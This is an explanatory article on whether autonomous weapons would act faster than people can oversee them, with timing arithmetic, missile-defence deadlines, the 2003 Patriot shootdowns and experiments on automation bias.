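# AI-run warships and drones: would they decide faster than people can oversee?

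## What is claimed, and what would make it true?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as shooting down missiles close to a ship. Artificial intelligence (AI) now lets engineers give such weapons a wider range of jobs, and governments are arguing about how much of the fighting to hand over. Speed is one of the main issues in that argument. Some people hold that large numbers of AI systems, each operating at high speed on board its own ship, aircraft or spacecraft, would make military decisions faster than any human could check them. Some of them want to restrict the machines for this reason, while others want to build them before an enemy does.

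The claim combines four others. Three concern how long engagements last, the link between a machine and a distant operator, and how many machines one person can watch. The fourth is political, that fear of a faster enemy will lead governments to remove human oversight whether or not physical limits make this necessary. Any of these can be true while the rest are false, and they need different kinds of evidence.

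### The terms

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is close to the Pentagon's, which Horowitz (2025) sets out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. An early example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, but warns that different groups use competing definitions of "autonomous weapons".

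Diplomats have narrowed the gap somewhat. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, provisionally agreed in its *Rolling Text* (2025) to describe these weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, has since urged states not to weaken the definition in the group's draft report.

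Onboard AI is software that runs on the ship, drone or spacecraft and can act without a link to a control station. It does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US drone that destroys itself on impact, had onboard guidance that let them keep chasing a chosen target after the data link failed, but according to Just Security, a person still did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive.

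A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans which a person must approve. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir that merges data from satellites, radars and social media and picks out objects such as vehicles and buildings. Palantir says it can also alert users when a condition they have defined is met. Such software fires no weapons, but it speeds up the work before a decision, which leaves the person as the slowest step. It can also make that person careless. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, lists overconfidence in the output as a risk even at the lowest level of autonomy, where a person makes every decision.

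Tempo is how fast a force observes, decides and acts. Military writers usually describe it using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US colonel John Boyd introduced. An artillery unit that spots a target, checks it and fires within two minutes has a higher tempo than one that needs twenty.

The same loop supplies the names for a person's position relative to the machine:

- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack before it happens. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, reportedly works this way in the field. When it has found a possible target, an operator decides whether it strikes.
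- **On the loop:** the machine attacks by default and a person watching can stop it. The Phalanx gun on many warships can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, while the crew can order it to cease fire.
- **Out of the loop:** no person can approve or stop the attack once someone has released the machine. The crudest example is much older than AI. A sea mine without remote control explodes under whatever ship sets it off, long after the crew that laid it has sailed away.

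These positions describe how a force uses a machine at least as much as how engineers built it. Anduril markets the same Altius as a drone with an operator on the loop, because it can complete a whole mission alone. According to Just Security, procedure is part of what keeps the drone in the more cautious category. Horowitz points out that US policy does not require a person to be in the loop.

### A test in seconds

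Whether a person can oversee an attack while it is under way is partly a matter of arithmetic. A person can oversee a single attack only if

time available ≥ link delay + human decision time + time to carry out the order

Time available runs from the first usable warning to the moment by which the order must have taken effect. Link delay is the time data takes to reach the person plus the time an order takes to return.

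Some invented numbers show how the test works. An uncrewed ship detects a missile 60 seconds before impact. Link delay to an officer ashore is 2 seconds, the officer needs 20 seconds to decide, and the ship's defences need 10 seconds to act. The total is 32 seconds, so the officer is in time. Each part of the speed claim then changes a different number:

| Part of the claim | What changes | Example | Result |
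|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time available shrinks | A missile twice as fast, detected at the same distance, leaves 30 seconds | 32 seconds needed, 30 available: too late |
| Distance and jamming | Link delay grows | A jammer blocks the link for an extra 30 seconds | 62 seconds needed, 60 available: too late |
| Numbers | The wait for a person's attention grows | Three missiles arrive together and the officer takes them in turn, so the third waits 40 seconds | 72 seconds needed, 60 available: too late for the third |

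The second missile in the last row still passes, at 52 seconds. More missiles therefore reduce oversight gradually, while constant jamming ends it at once, however long the warning. Distance falls between the two because it adds a delay that planners can calculate in advance.

The last term, the time to carry out the order, is the same whoever decides. In the example, the ship's defences take 10 of the 32 seconds, so handing the decision to a machine can save at most 22. The same saving would rarely change the outcome where a weapon takes ten minutes to reach its target. The case for removing the person is strongest where the warning is short and link delay and human decision time make up most of the total.

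The consequences of failing the test depend on the officer's role. If the officer is in the loop and must approve the shot, the ship doesn't fire and the missile hits it. If the officer is on the loop and can only veto the shot, the ship fires before the officer can stop a mistake, such as shooting at an airliner mistaken for a missile. People can agree on every number and still disagree about what to do, because some fear losing the ship and others fear hitting an airliner.

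Passing the test does not prove much either, because an officer can always press "approve" within a second. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national-security outlet, a person who has to review machine-made target lists at the speed of an operation can catch obvious errors but cannot check the reasoning, and under pressure the review becomes a rubber stamp. The author considers this the worst of both options, since the review still causes delay without providing protection. The test should therefore use the time a person needs to make a decision that could really go either way. Meeting the inequality is only a minimum condition, because a person with enough time may still lack the information or training to judge well.

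### Before, during and after

The test applies only during an attack. People can also oversee a weapon before launch and after the attack, and the speed claim is much weaker at those stages.

Before launch, designers decide what the weapon can do, testers try to make it fail, and commanders choose the kind of target, the area and the duration. This can take months. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, relies heavily on this stage. It requires testing against adversaries who adapt, and weapons that complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get further input from its operator. Getting input requires a communications link and enough time for the operator to respond. Ending the attack requires neither, provided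 the weapon can detect that it has exceeded its limits.

During the attack, whether people can oversee the system depends on the inequality. The speed claim is strongest at this stage, which much of the writing on the subject treats as the whole of human control.

After an attack, investigators can work out what happened, courts can assign blame, and engineers can change the software before the next use. This review comes too late to help whoever the weapon hit, but it can still control a long campaign of separate attacks if each review is finished before many more attacks follow. The Cipher Brief piece argues that when operators cannot verify what a machine proposes, more of the responsibility moves to the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what it could do. That is a reason for the review to focus more on the choices made before launch and less on the person at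 the screen.

The attack itself might therefore happen too fast for people to oversee, even while they keep a good deal of control through the limits they set. How much control they keep depends on how well they can foresee the situations the machine will face.

### Where the idea came from

The argument that machines could act too fast for people to oversee them predates AI-run warships and drones. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, made it in a December 1959 lecture that became the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that people can lose control of a machine simply because they are too slow. By the time a driver sees the danger and stops the car, it may already have hit the wall. Wiener attributed the danger to machines and their overseers working at speeds too different for them to stay coordinated.

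Wiener's evidence was checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. He thought that similar machines might one day be in charge of pushing the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because getting enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by those rules while the country was destroyed.

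The article is most useful on the information an overseer needs. Wiener compared an overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signals report the position of the limbs. The power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who does not know that it needs stopping. Wiener's other example shows that even a slow machine can escape oversight if the warning comes late enough. The owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output goes bankrupt because the news of unsold stock arrives six months late. In terms of the inequality, the first usable warning came after the damage, so the time available was zero.

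Four decades later the argument appeared in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that war had nearly always taken place in "human space", the battlefield that people can see and hear, and that radar, cruise missiles and the Phalanx had begun to move it out of that space. Adams also pointed to political momentum. In 2000 a US Senate committee had set the goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft would operate without crews within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. Neither goal was met on time. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, added that analysts in the 1960s had already predicted that human performance would matter much less in future combat. That record is a good reason to distrust the dates in such forecasts, but it doesn't change the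 arithmetic.

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, gave the best-known version in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They used the word "hyperwar" for a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). People would give broad instructions, and machines would take "thousands of individual decisions" with no further input. The essay covers all three technical parts of the claim. Allen and Husain argued that software costs little to copy, so the supply of decisions is nearly unlimited, and that remote piloting suffers from delay and jamming.

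The essay relies heavily on two fictional battles. In the first, a swarm (many drones that coordinate with one another without being steered individually) cripples a US destroyer whose crew cannot react in time. In the second, set in 2027, the captain of a newer ship releases autonomous defenders with a sweep of the hand, and the ship survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that nearly every step that needed a human had put the ship at risk. Allen and Husain chose the speeds in their story, so it is not evidence that real battles run at those speeds. Even in the story, a person decides within seconds to release the defenders, and that one decision covers the whole battle. Allen and Husain (2021) later restated the thesis more mildly in *AI Will Change War*, writing that automation would eventually minimise human control over most decisions.

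Similar ideas had surfaced in China. Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, surveyed Chinese-language military writing for *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She reported that some thinkers in the Chinese military expected combat to reach a "singularity", a point at which the human mind could no longer keep up. Commanders would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping final authority without taking part in each decision. Other writers have sometimes wrongly cited this as Chinese policy. Kania found no formal Chinese military strategy for AI, thought that officers probably disagreed among themselves, and described the work as early speculation and experiment.

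A game had shaped that speculation more than any war had. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, and the Chinese military held high-level seminars in response. But players take turns in Go, as they do in Wiener's checkers. AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, and making them sooner would not have helped it. Both games are evidence that a machine can out-think a person, but not that it would leave the person no time to think.

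The claim in its current form comes from a piece in The Cipher Brief, which says that as long as a person sits at the "decide" step, the whole cycle runs at human speed. The piece includes measured speeds, but they come from computer security. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The piece starts with computer security deliberately and calls lethal weapons a harder case, mainly for moral reasons. The two cases also differ physically, because malicious code reaches its target almost at once, while a missile or drone takes time to arrive, and a defender who sees it coming can use that time to decide.

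## How much time does fast combat leave a person, and what do people do with it?

A ship's crew first sees a low-flying missile when it comes over the radar's horizon. The curve of the Earth sets that distance:

radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

The factor of 4.12 includes a small allowance for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves downward. A radar 20 metres above the water can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 92 seconds later. At 1,000 metres per second it arrives after 28 seconds.

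The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar takes 10 seconds to confirm a detection, the captain wants to stop the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, and the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres per second. With these invented figures, the crew has about 60 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 7 to decide about the faster one. In a minute, an officer can radio another ship or ask a colleague for a second opinion, but in seven seconds they can do little more than react to a prompt.

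An aircraft carrying a radar at 3,000 metres would detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres away, giving nearly four minutes' warning even of the faster one. A navy can therefore gain time this way instead of giving the decision to a machine, provided it can keep the aircraft in the air and the data link working.

Slow weapons can leave just as little time. A quadcopter flying at 30 metres per second, first seen 1 kilometre away, arrives in 33 seconds. If trees hide it until it is 200 metres away, 7 seconds remain.

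### Shooting down missiles from orbit

Some of the tightest deadlines now under discussion come from Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines burn. After that, the missile can release its warheads along with decoys, which makes the attack harder to stop.

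The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives a timeline for intercepting the Hwasong-18, a North Korean solid-fuel ICBM. Sensors would detect the launch after about 30 seconds, and computers would need another 15 to work out where to aim. Interceptors in orbit would have to hit the missile within about 165 seconds of launch. That leaves 120 seconds, all of which the interceptor needs for its flight. The basic estimate therefore assumes that interceptors fire almost automatically, with no time for anyone to decide.

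A government could still give a person 30 seconds to decide, but the interceptor would then have 90 seconds to fly instead of 120, so it couldn't reach as far. The area it can cover shrinks faster than its reach, so the defender would have to buy more interceptors to fill the gaps.

| Attack | Interceptors needed with no decision time | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel, burns longer) | 400 | 500 |
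| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Defending against a single Hwasong-18 takes 2,000 more interceptors if people are given half a minute to decide. At the study's prices, each interceptor in orbit costs roughly $20 million to $33 million, which brings the total for the extra 2,000 to $40 billion to $65 billion. Cheaper rockets could cut that by a factor of ten or more, according to the American Physical Society.

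In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) modelled total intervals of 15, 30 and 45 seconds between a missile's launch and the interceptor's departure. The shortest would require a breakthrough in sensors and leave practically no time to decide, so the system might attack a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. In *The "Golden Dome"*, Lamb (2026) estimated that the defender would usually need 30 seconds or more just to establish that a rocket was an ICBM on an attacking course. Lamb chaired the American Physical Society's study, so the two estimates are not independent. If both estimates are right, a person given 30 seconds would spend them identifying the rocket, with little time left to weigh whether to shoot.

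Supporters of such systems have been more optimistic about sensors. Lair and colleagues cite the physicist Gregory Canavan, who argued in 2003 that new satellites would make a 30-second interval possible. Designers could use any time that better sensors save to let a person decide, or to build a cheaper constellation in which nobody does.

The US National Academies concluded that, with surface-based boost-phase interceptors, the commander on the spot would need advance permission to fire as soon as a threatening missile appeared. A person would still decide whether to allow firing, but would do so before the missile appeared and without seeing it.

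The deadline comes from choosing to attack the missile while it is boosting. An ICBM takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, and its warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 of those minutes. A defence that targets the coasting warhead gives a person far more time, but it has to cope with the decoys.

### How automatic defences fire

The Phalanx gun, a warship's last defence, is effective to about 1.5 kilometres. A missile crosses that distance in 5 seconds at 300 metres per second and in 1.5 seconds at 1,000. One radar searches for objects, and software checks their speed and course against set limits to judge whether they threaten the ship. A second radar tracks the target and, once the gun fires, the bullets too, so that a computer can correct the aim. In manual mode a sailor must press the button to fire after the system recommends it. In automatic mode the sailor is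 on the loop, which means the gun can fire without approval while the sailor supervises and can intervene.

Aegis, the combat system on many larger US warships, works over much greater distances. Its crew can set rules in advance for which tracked objects count as threats, based on features such as speed, height and heading. They can also choose whether a person must act before each launch or the ship fires automatically at any tracked object that fits the rules. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a policy article from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts the time Aegis takes from detection to engagement at "seconds", with supervisors able to override the system's matching of weapons to targets.

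The US Army's Patriot, which defends against aircraft and missiles from the ground, has the best-documented sequence:

1. The radar detects an object and software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, the system also sends a coded radio query, known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer.
2. Operators see the result as an icon on a screen. They add what they know from headquarters and other units, and judge whether the object is a valid target.
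3. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot holds fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
4. The interceptor flies towards a point that the computer calculated before launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how radio updates can change its course before its own radar takes over. An operator can still abort it in flight.

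The third step moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, considered that change much bigger than it looks. Hawley wrote that operators in automatic mode had few chances to influence the engagement, so in practice they had to accept nearly all of the automation or none of it.

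Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, which was designed to shoot down Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken shot at an unknown object would have mattered little. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army introduced it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles were too fast for operators to handle each step themselves, so the Army switched to automatic mode. In Hawley's view, it came out of the war far too confident in that mode. He warned colleagues about this in 1992 and "got nowhere".

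### What AI pilots have shown

These defences follow fixed rules. Experiments with AI pilots instead test how quickly a program can steer an aircraft from moment to moment. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held simulated dogfights in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The simulator gave the program exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors.

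Real flights followed with the X-62A, an F-16 that engineers had modified so software could fly it. In September 2023, it flew a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*, people aboard the X-62A could take over if necessary, and the military called the test a success but did not disclose who won. The flight is therefore good evidence that an AI can fly a dogfight in a real aircraft, but it doesn't show whether the AI can beat a human pilot.

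Drone racing has clearer results. In 2023 Swift, a quadcopter from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, using only its own camera and motion sensors. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots took about 220. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi.

Saving 180 milliseconds on every correction can decide a race or a turning fight, but it would hardly matter to an officer with seven seconds to identify a target, let alone sixty. The races and dogfights also began after the most difficult decision for human oversight, which is whether the other aircraft is an enemy and whether to attack at all. A person could make that decision and leave the flying to the machine. These results strongly support automating the controls, but they are much weaker evidence about who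 should choose the target.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Before dawn on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time between detection and impact at less than ten seconds. According to the British military's accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004), the Americans had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's IFF, the system that identifies it as friendly, had failed, and a British minister's report described the Patriot troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology.

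Commanders responded by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false radar track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, destroying a US Navy F-18 and killing the pilot.

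An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board already knew the outcome and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. More time might have helped in the Tornado case, but it would have done little for an officer who had time to give an order and did not realise, or forgot under pressure, what it would set off. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces many military accidents to the development stage. If operators can comment on software only in final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and confusing controls end up in combat.

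The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three main failures. First, the IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Second, Patriot batteries received too little information from other units, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the Army operated Patriot in a way that suited a different war. Operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days they faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

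Those numbers would have been a problem even for a much better system. If software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms would be for friendly aircraft. An operator who trusted every alarm would shoot some of those aircraft down.

The same report counted Patriot's missile defence as a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. The task force did not ask the Army to give up automation, but it wanted operators to have more control over the system's main actions, with software, displays and training changed to support this. Training mattered partly because, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003),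 Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

### Wrong decisions without an autonomous weapon

People also make terrible mistakes when the decision is theirs. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain decided to fire, about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. They mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators later found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code.

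In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat this as algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice when it is right. They write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, which goes further than the Navy's finding. The crew could have worked this out from the data Aegis held. Either way, the error was the opposite of the one in the Tornado case, where people relied on a machine that was wrong and had far less time than the Vincennes crew.

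In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a similar failure on the ground. In Afghanistan in 2009, about twenty hours into a firefight, reports from Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners and intercepted enemy radio traffic all seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised the platoon to shoot, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two US soldiers. Ramos thinks AI might have spotted contradictions in the reports, but still wants a person to make such decisions in close ground combat, where soldiers have to read people's intentions. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons might work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

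The history of air defence is a reason for caution about that exception. All three aircraft in these cases were flying in what Ramos calls a structured environment, but a sky full of airliners and returning friendly aircraft is much harder for a machine to handle than an empty one. Hawley described Patriot's part of the sky as cluttered and ambiguous, and its software as too "brittle" to handle unusual situations reliably.

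### Experiments on trusting the machine

Accidents show that people can trust a machine too much or too little, but not how often they do either. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Participants used a short list of features to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. They gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst. They were also told that the adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

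People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much people knew about AI and how much they had used it. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People also switched slightly more often in the harder rounds.

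Changing an answer is not always a mistake, though, since the advice could be right. These participants had good reason to want help, because in practice, with clear pictures and no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than chance. A few more seconds would probably not have made them good at judging aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original survey who had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds where the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets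 and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. This result is weaker than it looks because the published totals roughly match all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they probably include many rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in them, rather than because they distrusted the AI.

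The experiment supports the idea that military training reduces automation bias, but it can't isolate training as the cause, because the cadets also had better practice scores, knew more about AI, and took part three years after the civilians. The cadets were also students working at a screen for course credit, not under real attack. The design doesn't show how much each extra second helps, because the harder rounds changed both the picture and the time. It also leaves out errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

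### When a veto comes too late

Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, argued that a machine that finishes an action before anyone can stop it has in practice acted without authority. The commander answers for the result "but never owned the decision". An enemy could also plan around a veto that is always too slow. In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argued that the operator in the Tornado case, with less than ten seconds to act, was a witness to an automated decision.

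The argument works well against a bare claim that someone was watching. It doesn't show that people had no influence, since someone chose the rules and switched on automatic mode. People can also sometimes veto a shot after launch. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and a longer flight gives them more time to do so. But the F-18 case shows how hard it is to abort a shot that nobody expected.

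Oktenli proposes that the system pause for a fixed period before any serious and irreversible action, and abort if no authorisation comes. A separate mechanism would enforce this, so that an enemy who fooled the AI could not also get it to lift the restriction. Low-stakes actions such as moving a sensor would need no pause. This suits an attack that can wait. For a ship under missile attack, aborting by default means being hit, so the rule would need an exception for the cases where time is shortest.

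Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal picture of their surroundings, and their understanding kept improving until about seven. Five seconds is a compromise between the two. The evidence is indirect, because a driver looking at a road has an easier task than an operator who must tell a Tornado jet from a missile on a screen.

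The proposal exempts defences against incoming weapons. Some systems that protect tanks have only milliseconds to stop a rocket, which leaves no time for a delay. Commanders could also waive the delay when a mission required it, but would then have to notify Congress. The delay would therefore apply mostly to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft.

How much a five-second delay matters depends on the kind of fight. An artillery unit that takes two minutes from spotting a target to firing would take about 4% longer. But when two armed drones meet at close range, five seconds could give the enemy the first shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the delay would be a disadvantage against an enemy that fires at machine speed. It argues that US forces already face delays from slow data and poor communications, and that waivers would cover the urgent cases. If a war consisted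 mainly of urgent cases, commanders might waive the rule most of the time.

Five seconds would not have saved the Tornado either, since the operator may have had nearly twice that. The group acknowledges this and says operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. With all of these, an operator might notice within five seconds that something is wrong, but would rarely have time to find out what.

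## What do distance and the speed of light do to human control?

Crews of Patriot batteries and Aegis ships work close to their weapons, so their orders arrive almost at once. Pilots of large US military drones often sit thousands of kilometres away. Their commands travel through ground networks and a satellite to reach the drone, and the video returns by the same route. A pilot therefore sees the enemy's position after a short delay, and the pilot's commands take effect after another.

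### Dogfights with a delay

In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, Thirtyacre (2022), a retired US Air Force colonel, measured how much command delay matters in a dogfight. The study put 29 fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator that delayed their commands by zero to 1.25 seconds, in quarter-second steps. The pilots did not know which of the six delays they had. Each pilot flew with every delay twice, once in a high-speed fight and once in a low-speed one, for a total of 348 dogfights.

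The high-speed fights began with the two aircraft 6.5 kilometres apart, flying straight at each other at about 830 kilometres per hour. The low-speed fights began with them side by side at little more than half that speed. Software flew the enemy aircraft and kept trying to shoot the pilot with its gun. Towards the end of each fight, Thirtyacre scored the pilot's position from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to 1 (directly behind the enemy and pointing at it).

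A delay of 0.25 seconds did no measurable harm, and pilots often failed to notice it. Compared with no delay, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the average score by 0.406 in the high-speed fights and 0.470 in the low-speed ones. Equal pilots in equal aircraft would average about zero, so Thirtyacre expects a remote pilot whose score drops by 0.406 to be firmly on the defensive and probably lose the fight. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots struggled to control the aircraft at all and often hit the ground.

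The delay did most of its harm by making the aircraft harder to steer. Pilots rolling to a new angle would stop short or roll past it, and then had to correct the error with the same delay. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, they also had trouble controlling their speed. They spent most of their time on these corrections and only occasionally returned to observing the fight. High-speed fights involved long, steady turns with less to correct, which may be why scores in those fights hardly changed between 0.5 and 1 second of delay.

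Thirtyacre gave the pilots a better aircraft than their opponent's because a future combat drone would probably have that advantage. The pilots pulled up to 11 g (11 times the force of gravity), while the opponent never exceeded 7.3 g. Even at the longest delay, many could still get behind the enemy, and one averaged a score of 0.668. The drop in scores as the delay grew is therefore more informative than the scores themselves. The simulation left out sensors and weapons, so it measured who got into a good position to shoot, which is only part of winning.

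The study is good evidence against steering a fighter by hand over a slow link. Thirtyacre suggests letting the aircraft manage its own speed and giving the pilot a display that predicts its movements. Like the AI dogfights and drone races, the study is much weaker evidence about the decision to attack, because steering takes hundreds of small commands, each depending on the result of the last, while approving an attack may take only one. An officer with 60 seconds to decide still has almost 59 after a delay of 1.25 seconds.

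### How much of the delay comes from light

Thirtyacre, citing a 2005 Dutch study, puts the delay on long-distance drone links at 0.25 to 1 second each way, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for the round trip. The pilots could often cope with half a second, but two seconds is longer than the delay that made them crash. Part of this is light delay, the time a signal needs to cover the distance at the speed of light, which no technology can remove.

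| Where the machine is | Light delay one way | Light delay there and back |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite 550 km overhead | 0.002 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| Geostationary satellite, 35,800 km up | 0.12 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars at its nearest | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |

A geostationary satellite orbits at the height where it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so it stays above the same spot. When a drone pilot uses one as a relay, each command travels up to the satellite and back down, and so does each video image. At the speed of light, those four trips take 0.48 seconds in total. This travel time accounts for nearly all of the delay on the fastest links in Thirtyacre's range, but only about a quarter of it on the slowest. Equipment and ground networks cause the rest.

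Engineers can often shorten the signal's route, though they can't make the signal faster. Satellites in low orbit cut the time for the four trips to less than a hundredth of a second. The signal must still cross the Earth's surface, and optical fibre carries it at about 70% of the speed of light (Sandberg, 2018, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*). A pilot 10,000 kilometres from the drone would then have a round trip of about a tenth of a second, plus any delay from the equipment. That is well below the delay that Thirtyacre's pilots failed to notice.

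So on Earth, light delay rarely prevents a person from overseeing an attack. Sandberg, a researcher on future technology who was then at Oxford, points out that computers can still become many times faster, while communication has already reached its speed limit. This is a reason to expect light delay to make up a growing share of the total.

### A satellite under attack

Some writers treat light delay as decisive even near Earth. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a 2026 article in The Space Review, describes a hypothetical case in which a spacecraft closes in on a US early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit, leaving "mere seconds" to dodge or fight back. According to the article, a "massive light-time delay" between the satellite and the ground makes human control physically impossible.

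A signal takes 0.24 seconds to reach the satellite and return, so moving the command centre into orbit beside it would save only that much time. In the article's account of the response, an operator sees the threat on a screen, analyses its path, gets approval from superiors and sends the command. If the whole response took two minutes, the signal delay would account for 0.2% of it.

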